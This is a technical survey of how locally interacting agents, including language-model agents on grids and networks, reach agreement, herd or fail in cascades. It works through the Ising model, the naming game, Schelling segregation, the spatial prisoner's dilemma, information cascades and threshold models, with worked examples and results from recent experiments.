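# Grid and network simulations of coordination, herding and cascading failure among AI agents

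## How a simulation of locally interacting agents works

A simulation of locally interacting agents is a computer model in which many agents each respond to a few others and no central controller directs the group. An agent can be as simple as a cell that is either on or off. Physicists, biologists and social scientists have used such models for decades to study magnets, flocks, traffic and segregated cities, because simple local rules often produce group behaviour that is hard to predict from them. More recently, researchers have put *language-model agents* into these simulations. These are programs that choose their actions or messages by querying a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. The researchers want to know whether a group of such agents comes to agree, follows a mistake together or breaks down.

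### The parts of a simulation

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, built a simulation simple enough to illustrate each part. In each run, all the agents are copies of the same language model, and De Nobili tried three models. Each agent has a *state*, which is the information the simulation records about it that other agents can respond to. Here the state is "yes" or "no"; in other simulations it can be a time of day, a score or a position.

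The agents occupy a *grid*, or lattice, a regular arrangement of cells in which every interior cell has the same number of neighbours. De Nobili used square grids with sides of 10 to 35 cells. A network need not be regular, and any agent may be linked to any other. *Topology* is the pattern of who can interact with whom. An agent's *degree* is its number of neighbours, which is four for every cell on De Nobili's grid. A network can contain a hub, an agent whose degree is far above the average. In a well-mixed population, any agent can interact with any other.

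An agent's *neighbourhood* is the set of other agents whose state or messages it can take into account. On a square grid, the von Neumann neighbourhood consists of the four cells that share an edge with the agent's own, and the Moore neighbourhood adds the four that share only a corner. Neighbours need not be close in space. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026) arranged 50 agents in a ring, where distance meant only how far apart two agents were in the list. Each agent received the answers of the agents up to R places away on either side, so it had 2R neighbours (its *degree*).

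The *update rule* determines an agent's next state from its own present state, its neighbourhood or both. In older models the rule is a formula. In De Nobili's simulation it is a short prompt that lists the states of the four neighbours and asks which state the agent would like to have, and the program then writes the reply into the cell. Agents can update *synchronously*, all at once with each responding to the previous round, or *asynchronously*, one at a time. De Nobili's program repeatedly picks a cell at random and updates it, while Hirota and colleagues updated all 50 agents together.

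Whether agents act at the same time or in turn can change the outcome. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on an old computer science puzzle in which five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone takes the left fork at the same moment, nobody can eat. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents deadlocked in 90% of 30 episodes when they acted at once and in none of 30 when they took turns. Even with turn-taking, Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of 20 episodes and Grok 4.1 in 25%. Claude's agents mostly chose to wait until the 30-step limit ran out, which the benchmark also counts as deadlock. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may well do better, but the puzzle itself is difficult because identical agents in identical positions tend to make the same move.

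On a grid with hard edges, a corner cell has only two neighbours that share a side with it. *Minimal Local Simulation Foundations for LLM- and VLM-Driven Agents* (Hyodo, 2026) uses this kind of grid. Many researchers instead wrap the grid into a torus, joining the right edge to the left and the top to the bottom, so that every cell has the same number of neighbours. However, a checkerboard pattern fits a wrapped grid only if each side is an even number of cells long, and De Nobili found systematically different results on odd and even grids.

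Chance affects the starting states, the order of updates and the language model's replies, so a single run shows only one possible outcome. Hyodo describes a 20-agent example as an illustration of the software, not evidence about behaviour. De Nobili made at least six runs for each setting, each from a different random seed (the number that starts a random-number generator). In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, software by Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) kept starting new runs until the 95% confidence interval was no wider than 0.1, which took 20 runs.

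The last step is to choose a quantity that describes the whole group. De Nobili counts "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1 and takes the average, $m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i$, where $N$ is the number of agents and $s_i$ is the state of agent $i$. A value near +1 or −1 means agreement. A value of 0 means an even split, but a fine checkerboard and two solid halves both give 0, so researchers often measure agreement among neighbours as well. Neighbours can agree even when the group as a whole does not. Hirota and colleagues arranged agents in a ring and asked them for a time of day. In all 20 trials with a model at higher reasoning effort, neighbours gave similar times, but the answers went through the full 24 hours around the ring. When the researchers reshuffled the links so that each agent had the same number of neighbours but different ones, the agents reached a common time in all 25 of the main trials.

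### A checkerboard on a 4 by 4 grid

A small example shows how much timing can matter. A 4 by 4 grid whose edges wrap round starts as a checkerboard of 0s and 1s. Each cell copies the majority of its four neighbours, or stays the same if there is a tie.

Every 0 has four neighbours in state 1 and every 1 has four in state 0, so under synchronous updating all 16 cells flip at once. This produces the opposite checkerboard. In the next round they all flip back, and the grid alternates between the two patterns forever. Gärtner and Zehmakan (2017), in *(Biased) Majority Rule Cellular Automata*, explain that the synchronous rule always ends in either a fixed pattern or a cycle between two patterns. Nakar and Ron (2025), in *Characterizing and Testing Configuration Stability in Two-Dimensional Threshold Cellular Automata*, worked out what the final patterns look like on larger grids, where a checkerboard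 patch can keep flipping forever beside regions that never change.

Now update one randomly chosen cell at a time. To see why the blinking must end, count the neighbouring pairs that disagree. The grid has 32 neighbouring pairs, and on the checkerboard all of them disagree. A cell changes only if at least three of its four neighbours differ from it, and after the change at most one does. So the first change removes four disagreeing pairs and every later change removes at least two, which means that the grid can change at most 15 times. (The argument fails under synchronous updating because a cell's neighbours change at the same moment as the cell itself.)

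Where the grid stops depends on the order in which the program happens to pick the cells:

```
start       agreement   stripes     block
0 1 0 1     1 1 1 1     1 1 1 1     1 1 0 0
1 0 1 0     1 1 1 1     1 1 1 1     1 1 0 0
0 1 0 1     1 1 1 1     0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0
1 0 1 0     1 1 1 1     0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0
```

The grid reaches each of these endings if the program first picks the 0s inside the region that will end up as 1s, and then the 1s outside it. With this tie rule, one-at-a-time updating can freeze the grid with a block in it, as well as lead to agreement or stripes, the two outcomes usually described. Each cell of the block has two neighbours like itself and two unlike, and a tie changes nothing. *Phase transitions in probabilistic cellular automata* (2013) points out that a cell with two neighbours like itself never changes under this kind of majority rule.

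The summary does hold if a coin toss settles ties, as in *Anomalous Ising freezing times* (2020). A corner of the block can then flip and the block breaks up, while the two-row stripes survive because each of their cells has three neighbours like itself. Spirin, Krapivsky and Redner found in *Freezing in Ising Ferromagnets* that grids starting from an even random mixture reached agreement in about two thirds of cases and froze into stripes in about one third. Those proportions may not apply to a checkerboard of 16 cells.

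Language-model agents can behave much like these cells. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, gave four current models a scoring rule that rewarded matching more neighbours, and every model followed its neighbours' majority in 256 of 256 queries. A checkerboard of such agents, all queried at once, should blink as the toy grid does.

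### Coordination, herding and cascades

*Coordination* means that agents settle on compatible, though not necessarily identical, actions without a central controller. Wang placed twelve language-model agents on a circular track with three lanes, six heading each way. Each agent received only the contents of the cells up to two places ahead and behind, with no memory and no messages. In five of eight runs, the mixed traffic separated into one-way lanes, and no agent was stuck during the last 20 rounds of those runs. Each condition was run only once, so the results show that this kind of coordination is possible but give little evidence of how often to expect it.

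*Herding* means that agents copy others instead of using their own information. Hirota and colleagues also had agents score short passages from 1 to 100. Each agent began with a private first impression and then received its neighbours' scores. An agent whose first impression was 20 would be herding if it wrote 80 only because its neighbours had written 80. The scores alone don't show whether this happened, because an agent might also change its score after reconsidering the passage.

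A *cascade* is a chain in which each agent's change causes other agents to change. Hyodo's grid contains fires that only agents within a certain radius can detect. Other agents can learn of a fire only through messages. If an agent near the fire warns a neighbour, who moves away and warns the next, the warnings form a cascade. Hyodo designed the scenario so that this could happen but did not measure whether it did.

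In a *cascading failure*, an error, an overload or a breakdown spreads from one agent to the next. For example, the first agent on Hyodo's grid might misread its prompt and report a fire that does not exist, and each recipient might pass the alarm on and flee, until every agent has acted on the first one's error. The deadlock at the table of forks is a different kind of failure, because it happens when the agents' choices conflict and does not require a fault to spread.

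Herding and cascades often occur together, but herding describes why an agent changes, while a cascade describes how changes spread. If a hundred agents all copy one published poll at the same moment, they are herding, but the change doesn't pass from one agent to the next. A program that stops because the program supplying its data has stopped is part of a cascade, even though it hasn't copied anyone.

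### Why agents end up alike

Suppose that every agent on a grid finishes with the same answer. There are three quite different ways in which this can come about.

The agents may have influenced one another. In the checkerboard example, this is the only possibility because the rule treats 0 and 1 alike and nothing exists outside the grid.

Agents may share an *intrinsic bias*, a preference for one answer whatever their neighbours do. Copies of the same language model will tend to have the same bias. If the model tends to answer "yes", a grid of its copies fills up with "yes" even if no copy responds to the others. *Physics of Agents* (2026) therefore gives bias and social pressure separate terms in its equations. De Nobili estimated both from records of the updates and found that bias far outweighed social pressure in all three models.

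Agents may also act alike because they are reacting to the same surroundings. At step seven of Hyodo's example, 10 of the 20 agents stood within range of at least one fire. If all 10 had walked away, they would have acted alike without communicating.

Only influence comes from an agent's neighbours. A simple way to check for it is to run the same agents in the same conditions without any information about their neighbours. Any agreement that remains must come from bias or surroundings. Wang took a narrower precaution and shuffled the names of the options from query to query in every group task, so that a preference for the letter A could not be mistaken for order. Bias and surroundings are harder to tell apart when every agent receives the same prompt, and De Nobili reports that changes to the prompt could dramatically shift the balance between bias and influence.

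The distinction matters to anyone who treats agreement among agents as evidence. De Nobili argues that if a hundred copies of a model agree because of a shared bias, their answers are no stronger evidence than one model's answer repeated a hundred times. Agreement that comes from the copies influencing one another at least depends on what they exchanged.

### Why researchers use such models for AI agents

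Simple rules run much faster than language models, so researchers can use them to explore a question widely and save language models for the settings that matter most. Blando and colleagues tested a language model in the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents of two groups move to an empty cell when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The language model did the counting for only one of roughly 320 agents on the grid. Twenty runs of the ordinary model took about 2 seconds, while twenty runs with the one language-model agent took 8,917 seconds, or about two and a half hours. De Nobili's study, with a language model in every cell, needed around a billion queries. Changing one rule at a time also makes a result easier to interpret. In Blando and colleagues' experiment, the group behaved the same with and without the language model, but if it had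 behaved differently, only the language model could have explained the change.

Simulations also have the advantage of being repeatable, though less so with language models. An ordinary simulation produces the same run whenever it starts from the same seed. De Nobili found that the same model, seed and prompt could give slightly different numbers on different graphics processors, and kept all the main runs on identical hardware. With language models, a second team can usually hope to reproduce only the spread of outcomes over many runs.

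The strongest reason to use a simulation is probably that researchers can control which agents see each other. Hirota and colleagues could change each agent's neighbours while keeping the number of neighbours fixed, which let them test the effect of topology by itself. This is seldom possible with deployed agents, which often interact through a shared codebase or under a coordinating program.

There are three kinds of evidence on AI agents. Mathematical models of agreement, herding and failure show what must follow from a stated rule. Experiments show what particular language models did under particular prompts. Some experiments put agents on fixed grids or in grid worlds where they move and gather resources. Others put them on networks where they form conventions, or in groups where opinions, errors or shortages can spread. Observations of deployed agents show what happens outside the laboratory,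 where nobody has set in advance which agents are neighbours.

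## Mathematical models of agreement and clustering on grids

Four classic models show how agents on a grid come to agree or split into patches. Each model's rules can be stated in a line or two, so a reader can check many of the results by hand and see which details of the rules affect them.

### The Ising model

The Ising model began in the 1920s as a description of a magnet. Each cell of the grid represents an atom that points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way, but heat flips some at random. Researchers now also use the model for opinions, with +1 and −1 standing for "yes" and "no".

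A common way to run the model is to pick one cell at random, give it a new state, and repeat. The new state is +1 with probability

$$P(+1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(h + Jk)}}$$

where $k$ is the sum of the four neighbours' states. It is 4 if they are all +1, 0 if they are evenly split and −4 if they are all −1. The coupling $J$ measures how strongly the neighbours pull, and $h$ is the cell's intrinsic bias towards +1. Both are scaled by temperature, so a hotter magnet has a smaller $J$ and a smaller $h$, and chance plays a larger part.

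With no bias and $J = 0.44$, a cell becomes +1 with probability 97% if four of its neighbours are +1, 85% if three are, and 50% if two are. As $J$ grows, the rule approaches the majority rule of the checkerboard example, with ties broken by a coin toss.

When $h = 0$, the model has a tipping point at $J = \frac{1}{2}\ln(1+\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.44. Below it, patches of agreement form and dissolve, and on a large grid the two states stay evenly balanced. Above it, one state takes over most of the grid. The physicist C. N. Yang published an exact formula in 1952 for how far the balance tips on an infinite grid above this point:

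$$|m| = \left(1 - \sinh(2J)^{-4}\right)^{1/8}$$

where $m$ is the average state. At $J = 0.44$, just short of the tipping point, the average is 0. At $J = 0.45$ it is 0.75, which means that about 87% of the cells share a state. Yet the probability that a cell follows four unanimous neighbours has risen only from 97.1% to 97.3%. Someone who studied one agent at a time would hardly notice a difference that decides whether the whole group agrees. (On a small grid the change is more gradual.)

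The tipping point of 0.44 is for a square grid where each cell has four neighbours. On a triangular grid, where each cell has six, it is about 0.27. A ring, where each cell has two, has no tipping point, because random changes keep breaking the ring into segments at any finite $J$.

Above the tipping point, agreement spreads as patches grow. A random mixture quickly sorts into many small patches, and from then on most changes happen along their borders. As on the 4 by 4 grid with coin-toss ties, straight borders mostly hold while corners wear away. Small patches have little straight border, so they shrink and vanish as the larger patches around them take over their cells.

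This process is slow. Lipowski and Lipowski (2017), in *Language competition in a population of migrating agents*, give the standard estimate that a patch $M$ cells across lasts for about $M^2$ rounds, where a round is one update per cell on average. A grid with sides of $L$ cells therefore needs roughly $L^2$ rounds to agree. Increasing the side from 10 cells to 35, the range De Nobili used, would multiply the number of rounds by about 12. Each round would also have about 12 times as many updates, so the total number of updates would rise about 150-fold. A researcher who finds agreement on a small grid and patches on a large one may have stopped the larger run too early.

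With any bias, the sharp tipping point disappears, and given enough time the favoured state has the majority at every value of $J$. According to Lipowski and Lipowski, a patch of the disfavoured state shrinks at a steady speed, so its lifetime grows only in proportion to $M$. A patch of the favoured state grows without limit once it exceeds a certain size. If the bias is large compared with the coupling, neighbours have little effect. For example, with $h = 1$ and $J = 0.1$, a cell whose four neighbours are all −1 still becomes +1 with probability 77%. The bias of De Nobili's language-model agents likewise far outweighed the pull of their neighbours.

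### The naming game

The naming game models how a group settles on a convention when any agent can invent one, unlike the Ising model, where the two options exist from the start. The game grew out of the Talking Heads experiment, in which software agents looked at objects through digital cameras and negotiated names for them.

*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, 2006) reduced the naming game to a few rules. Each agent starts with an empty list of words for one object. At each step the program picks a speaker and a hearer. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer doesn't have the word, it adds the word to its list. If it does, both agents delete all their other words.

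For example, a speaker that knows *dax* and *wug* meets a hearer that knows *wug* and *fep*. If the speaker says *dax*, the attempt fails and the hearer now knows three words. If the speaker says *wug*, the attempt succeeds and both agents keep only *wug*.

In a well-mixed population, this produces a long period of disagreement and then sudden agreement. Among 1,000 agents, about 500 different words are in use at the peak. After the first 1,000 games, only about three attempts in a thousand succeed. The agents' word lists slowly overlap more, until successes delete words faster than failures add them and one word takes over. This change is steeper in larger populations. Agreement is certain in the end, because from any state there is some chance that one agent will speak to each of the others twice and use the same word every time, which would leave everyone with that word. Because this chance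 keeps recurring, such a sequence eventually happens, but this argument can't be used to estimate when.

A second paper from 2006 put the same agents on grids, where they could talk only to their nearest neighbours. Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues, in *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games*, found that the number of games needed for agreement depends heavily on topology:

| Who can talk to whom | Games until agreement, for $N$ agents | Increase if there are 100 times as many agents |
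|---|---|---|
| Anyone to anyone (well-mixed) | about $N^{1.5}$ | 1,000 times |
| Nearest neighbours on a square grid | about $N^2$ | 10,000 times |
| Nearest neighbours on a line | about $N^3$ | 1,000,000 times |

The exponents for the line and the grid come from how fast patches grow. After $t$ games, the typical patch is about $\sqrt{t/N}$ agents across. Agreement requires a patch as wide as the whole population, which is $N$ agents on a line and $\sqrt{N}$ on a square grid. Setting the two widths equal gives $N^3$ games for the line and $N^2$ for the grid.

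Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues analyzed the model for agents arranged in a line. Where a patch using one word meets a patch using another, a few agents may know both words. This zone stays thin, with no agents in it about 59% of the time and one agent about 34% of the time. The border moves left and right at random, and when two borders meet, the patch between them disappears. Large patches take a long time to merge because a border moving at random takes a hundred times as long to travel ten times as far.

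Agents on a grid understand their neighbours early, even though the group as a whole agrees late. With 1,024 agents, a square grid has only 2,048 possible pairs, compared with 523,776 in a well-mixed population, so neighbours soon meet again and reuse each other's words. Each agent on a grid also needs to remember only a few words, whereas the peak length of an agent's word list in a well-mixed population grows with the square root of $N$. This pattern matches what Hirota and colleagues saw in a ring of language-model agents, which agreed locally but not globally.

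These results assume that no word has an advantage. Lipowski and Lipowski let the agents wander over a partly empty grid. When all agents moved equally readily, a patch of side $M$ still lasted for about $M^2$ rounds, as in the Ising model. When the users of one word moved less than the users of the other, the slower users' word spread, probably because slow agents form dense clusters and a faster agent that joins a cluster soon has several neighbours using their word. The effect on the group was like that of the bias $h$, although the rules of conversation treated both words alike. Experimenters who have since run the naming game with language models have the same difficulty telling a preference from a side effect of the set-up.

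### Schelling's model of segregation

Patches can also form when agents move but never change their state, as in Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. An agent is content if at least a fraction $\tau$ of its neighbours belong to its own group. A discontented agent can move to an empty cell or swap places with a discontented agent of the other group.

The following example uses a 4 by 4 grid with wrapped edges, eight agents from each group and $\tau = 1/2$, so an agent is content when at least two of its four neighbours belong to its own group. The grid starts as a checkerboard, so no agent has a neighbour from its own group.

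```
start       1 swap      2 swaps     3 swaps     4 swaps
A B A B     A A A B     A A A A     A A A A     A A A A
B A B A     B A B A     B A B A     A A B A     A A A A
A B A B     A B B B     B B B B     B B B B     B B B B
B A B A     B A B A     B A B A     B B B A     B B B B

mixed neighbouring pairs:
32          24          16          12          8
```

In the first swap, the second agent in the top row changes places with the third agent in the third row. Each goes from having no neighbours of its own group to having four. The second swap does the same for another pair. Every agent in the first and third rows is then content, but every agent in the other two rows has only one neighbour of its own group. Two more swaps make those agents content too, and the groups end up in separate halves.

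At the end, three quarters of every agent's neighbours belong to its own group, although every agent would have been content with half. A pattern of 2 by 2 blocks would have given everyone exactly half. The swaps went further because an agent that leaves a bad position often lands in one much better than it needed, and its departure and arrival also change the neighbourhoods of up to eight others. The sequence above is one of many, and by symmetry another could equally have split the grid into left and right halves.

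The moves must eventually end if every swap lowers the number of mixed pairs. *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (Chauhan, Lenzner and Molitor, 2018) proves that every such swap does this on any network when $\tau$ is at most 1/2, because each discontented agent has more unlike than like neighbours and the swap turns one kind into the other. For higher thresholds, the proof requires every agent to have the same number of neighbours. The guarantee can fail when agents jump to empty cells and also try to be near a favourite spot. Some sequences of moves then repeat forever, even though each move leaves the agent that makes it better off.

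On a large grid, the separation is much stronger than in the small example. *Self-organized Segregation on the Grid* (Omidvar and Franceschetti, 2017) shows a simulation with a million cells, in which each agent's neighbourhood is a 21 by 21 square and the threshold is 42%. The simulation ended with every agent content and with large regions that held only one group. In this version of the model, a discontented agent switches group without moving, as if one resident had left and another had arrived. With a threshold of one half, this version is the Ising model without noise.

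They also proved that the expected size of the one-group region around an agent grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood when the threshold is between about 0.433 and 0.5. For thresholds between about 0.344 and 0.433, the same holds for regions that are almost entirely one group. Earlier work had shown that with a threshold below 1/4 and large neighbourhoods, the initial mixture almost certainly stays as it is.

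Within the range from 0.344 to 0.5, a lower threshold produces larger regions, even though it means agents are more tolerant. When agents are more tolerant, fewer of them are discontented at the start, so the places where separation begins are farther apart and each region has more room to grow before it meets another. Making every agent slightly more tolerant could therefore make the regions larger, but making them all much more tolerant would prevent the regions from forming.

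### The spatial prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and what is best for each player conflicts with what is best for both. In the version that Martin Nowak and Robert May used in *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* (1992), two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator earns $b$, which is greater than 1, and the cooperator earns nothing.

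In a well-mixed population, cooperation dies out because everyone faces the same mix of opponents, so a defector collects $b$ wherever a cooperator would collect 1. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a single defector is enough to take over a whole population of cooperators if agents copy successful strategies.

Nowak and May put the players on a grid. In their model, as described in *On the geometric structures in evolutionary games on square and triangular lattices* (Burovski, Malyutin and Shchur, 2018), each agent plays its eight Moore neighbours and itself. All agents then simultaneously adopt the strategy of the highest scorer in their neighbourhood. The rule uses no memory or randomness.

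Clustering protects cooperators because defectors at the edge of a cluster play mostly against each other, even though defection scores higher in any single encounter. Suppose a straight border separates a block of cooperators from a block of defectors. A cooperator on the border plays six games against cooperators (counting itself) and scores 6, while a cooperator one row further back scores 9. A defector on the border plays only three cooperators and scores $3b$. If $b$ is below 2, the highest scorer near a border defector is a cooperator, so the defector switches to cooperation. Border cooperators switch to defection only if $b$ is above 3, when $3b$ exceeds the 9 scored by the cooperators behind them.

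A defector at the corner of its block touches five cooperators and scores $5b$, which beats a score of 9 when $b$ is above 1.8. So for $b$ between 1.8 and 2, cooperators advance along straight borders while defectors advance from corners, and the pattern never settles. Burovski and colleagues simulated the game on a square grid and found that every cell kept changing in this range, while the share of cooperators fluctuated around 31%. For $b$ below 1.8, defectors formed a web that barely changed.

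Cooperators can also recover from near extinction. Schweitzer and colleagues ran a version with four neighbours and slightly different payoffs on a 40 by 40 grid, starting from an even random mixture. Most cooperators disappeared at first because they had too few cooperators around them. The survivors were in small clusters, which grew until cooperators were in the majority. The clusters grew because a cooperator on a straight border averaged 2.25 per game, while the defector opposite it averaged only 1.25. Defection never vanished, because a lone defector among cooperators earned 3.5 per game, more than the 3 earned by a cooperator surrounded by other cooperators.

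The prediction depends on the game, its payoffs and the shape of the grid. Burovski and colleagues found that patterns on a triangular grid were mostly static, with no regime in which they changed endlessly. In the spatial prisoner's dilemma on EvoLudo, a website that simulates evolutionary games, cooperators go extinct once the cost of cooperating is too high relative to the benefit. The site also shows that a grid can reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game. The best reply to a cooperator in that game is to defect and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, so a cluster of identical players has no advantage.

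### The dispute over updating order

Nowak and May updated all agents at the same moment. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, argued that Nowak and May's result depended on this simultaneous updating. They wrote that most social settings have no global clock, so people and animals act at different times, often on late or imperfect information.

To test the point, they filled a 99 by 99 grid with cooperators and put one defector in the centre. With synchronous updating, they reproduced Nowak and May's symmetrical, ever-changing pattern. Then they updated at most one agent at a time and kept everything else as similar as possible. Within about 100 generations every agent was defecting. The same happened from any starting pattern that contained at least one defector.

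Huberman and Glance also considered a possible defence of the original model, that synchronous updating might be a fair substitute for delayed information because agents in both cases respond to a situation that has already changed. When they gave out-of-date scores to agents that updated one at a time, cooperation returned, and longer delays produced more of it. However, they warned that a population with delays can behave in complicated ways that synchronous updating does not capture.

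Nowak and May replied in 1994, with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, that cooperation could survive under many conditions, including asynchronous updating. But Grilo and Correia (2008) note in *The Influence of Asynchronous Dynamics in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* that the three presented their results as snapshots of the grid, which makes it hard to tell how much the updating order affected the results.

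Grilo and Correia measured it. They used 2,500 agents on grids and on several kinds of irregular network, and varied the fraction of agents that update at each step from 10% to 100%. They also varied how strictly agents copy success. In their rule, the probability that agent $i$ cooperates next is

$$p_C(i) = \frac{\sum_l s_l\, G_l^{\,d}}{\sum_l G_l^{\,d}}$$

where the sums run over the agent and its neighbours, $G_l$ is the average payoff of agent $l$, and $s_l$ is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. The exponent $d$ sets the strictness. If the only candidates were a cooperator with payoff 2 and a defector with payoff 1, the agent would cooperate with probability 2/3 at $d = 1$ and 99.9% at $d = 10$. At infinite $d$ it always copies the best scorer, as in the original model.

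They tried 7,040 combinations of settings, with 30 runs of each. In the great majority, asynchronous updating produced more cooperation than synchronous updating. In the exceptions, agents almost always copied the best scorer. In many settings, there was no cooperation when all agents updated together, but it appeared as soon as slightly fewer than all of them did. It made little difference whether the program chose the agents at random or on a regular schedule.

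These results are compatible with those of Huberman and Glance, who had tested only the rule of always copying the best scorer. They correctly found that the famous patterns needed a global clock, but wrongly suggested that cooperation on a grid generally needs one. Grilo and Correia add that strict one-at-a-time updating is as artificial as a global clock, because real decisions overlap and take time to become known.

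The order of updating matters in other games too. EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations* reports that when players in the snowdrift game cooperate with some probability, a grid promotes cooperation under asynchronous updating and inhibits it under synchronous updating. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* (2022) uses random asynchronous updating in games where players gain by matching each other, because it prevents the group from being trapped in an oscillation like the blinking checkerboard. The realistic order depends on the population. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* treats synchronous updating as a model of species whose generations do not overlap, and asynchronous updating as one of species whose generations do. With language-model agents, whoever writes the controlling program often chooses the order, perhaps without realising that it could affect the result.

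### From a possible mechanism to a forecast

Each of these models shows that a certain local rule is enough to produce a certain pattern. Schelling's model, for example, shows that mild preferences can sharply divide a city even if no resident wants sharp division. It does not show that mild preferences divided any actual city, because discrimination by landlords or differences in income could produce the same pattern.

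To forecast a population's behavior, a researcher would have to measure how strongly its members respond to one another, what they prefer independently of that influence, who is connected to whom and when they act. Even good measurements may not be precise enough near a tipping point, where a change in the coupling from 0.44 to 0.45 changes the outcome. The agents would also have to keep following the rule that the researcher measured. Lipowski and Lipowski caution that their model is too simple to prove that the languages of settlers should outperform those of nomads.

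Some predictions are nevertheless more likely than others to carry over to new kinds of agent. The Ising model and the naming game have different rules, yet in both, the size of patches grows with the square root of time and large grids take a long time to reach agreement. That result probably does not depend much on how individual agents decide, as long as they have no bias and respond only to nearby agents. The level of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma is much less likely to carry over, because it can change completely with the payoffs, how strictly agents copy, or the order in which they update.

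## Mathematical models of herding and cascading failure

Models of herding and cascading failure describe how far a choice or breakdown spreads from one or a few agents, whereas the models above mostly describe whether a mixture of states settles. A choice or breakdown can spread because agents treat earlier choices as evidence, because they join in once enough others have, or because they pass on work they can't handle. These mechanisms are easy to confuse from outside, but an extra link or contrary evidence affects each of them differently.

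### Herding by inference

An agent that cares only about being right may still do best by copying others. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed this with a model in which people decide in turn, once each, whether to adopt something new. Each person has a private signal about whether adopting is a good idea and sees what everyone earlier chose, but not their signals. An *information cascade* begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own signal.

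Suppose signals are right 70% of the time. The first agent follows its signal. If the second agent's signal agrees with the first agent's choice, it makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is evenly balanced and the second agent needs a rule for ties. Once the first two choices match, the third agent copies them even if its own signal disagrees, because the evidence behind two matching choices outweighs one signal. The third agent's choice therefore gives the fourth no new information, so the fourth copies too, as does every agent after it. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

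The tie rule makes a surprisingly large difference:

| | Undecided agent follows its own signal | Undecided agent tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| First two choices both right | 0.49 | 0.595 |
| First two choices both wrong | 0.09 | 0.195 |
| First two choices differ | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Cascade is eventually wrong | 0.09/0.58, or 16% | 0.195/0.79, or 25% |

In the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, undecided agents toss a coin. This produces more wrong cascades than having them follow their own signals, because the second agent's toss can match the first agent's choice even when its signal does not. Cascades also start sooner. After ten agents, 0.04% of runs have no cascade with the coin toss, compared with 1.3% when undecided agents follow their own signals.

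Either way, the group does better than a single agent, which would be wrong 30% of the time, but it uses almost none of its members' information. A simple majority vote among 101 agents with independent signals would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. The information is lost because agents pass on their choices without the evidence for them. If everyone could see the earlier signals, enough contrary ones would reverse a mistake.

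A cascade is also fragile, however long it has lasted, because imitators add no evidence to that of the first few agents. A public signal slightly weaker than one private signal is therefore enough to make the next agent use its own signal again. A better-informed agent late in the queue can have the same effect.

A better-informed agent at the front can do harm. If the first agent's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second agent should always copy the first, and so should everyone after it. The whole group is then wrong 29% of the time. If the first agent's signal is right only 69% of the time, the second agent follows its own signal, later agents learn from both, and the cascade is wrong in only about 20% of runs. (These percentages assume that everyone knows how reliable the first agent is.)

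Real groups may contain some members who always copy and others who never do. Hisakado and Mori (2011), in *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model*, studied an endless series of votes in which "herders" vote with the current majority and independents vote for the correct candidate with probability $q$. Suppose that herders make up a fraction $p$ of the voters and the wrong candidate is ahead. The herders all vote for the wrong candidate, so the correct one receives a share $(1-p)q$ of new votes. The wrong candidate can keep its majority indefinitely only if this share is below one half, which means

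$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

If independents are right 70% of the time, the correct candidate always ends up ahead as long as herders make up less than about 29% of the group. Above that tipping point, the majority ends up right in some runs and wrong in others.

That result assumes that herders can see every earlier vote. When they see only the most recent one, Hisakado and Mori proved that no wrong majority can last. They also argued that the tipping point returns once herders see three or more recent votes, but their argument uses an approximation that treats votes as independent. With any fixed number of visible votes, a long enough run of correct votes by independents will eventually overturn a wrong majority, so the wrong state is probably long-lived rather than permanent.

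In these models, agents see earlier agents' choices and infer from them what those agents believed. No agent revises its own choice, but the group can recover when later agents choose differently. In the closest AI failure, a series of reviewing agents see earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them, and approve faulty work. The models' calculations may be too optimistic for copies of one language model, because their shared biases make two matching verdicts weaker evidence than two independent signals.

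### Thresholds in a crowd

People often join a collective action for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. A worker who wants to strike may wait until enough colleagues have committed, because striking with only a few others is risky. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes such a person by a *threshold*, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does.

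His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because nobody has a threshold of 1. A newspaper might report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

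To find the outcome for any crowd, let $r(t)$ be the proportion who have joined by step $t$ and $F(x)$ the proportion whose threshold is at most $x$. Then

$$r(t+1) = F(r(t))$$

and the process stops when $r = F(r)$. Granovetter applied this to thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 in a crowd of 100. As the spread of the curve increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about 6. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. The average threshold is 25 on both sides of the jump, so someone who knew only the average could not predict the outcome.

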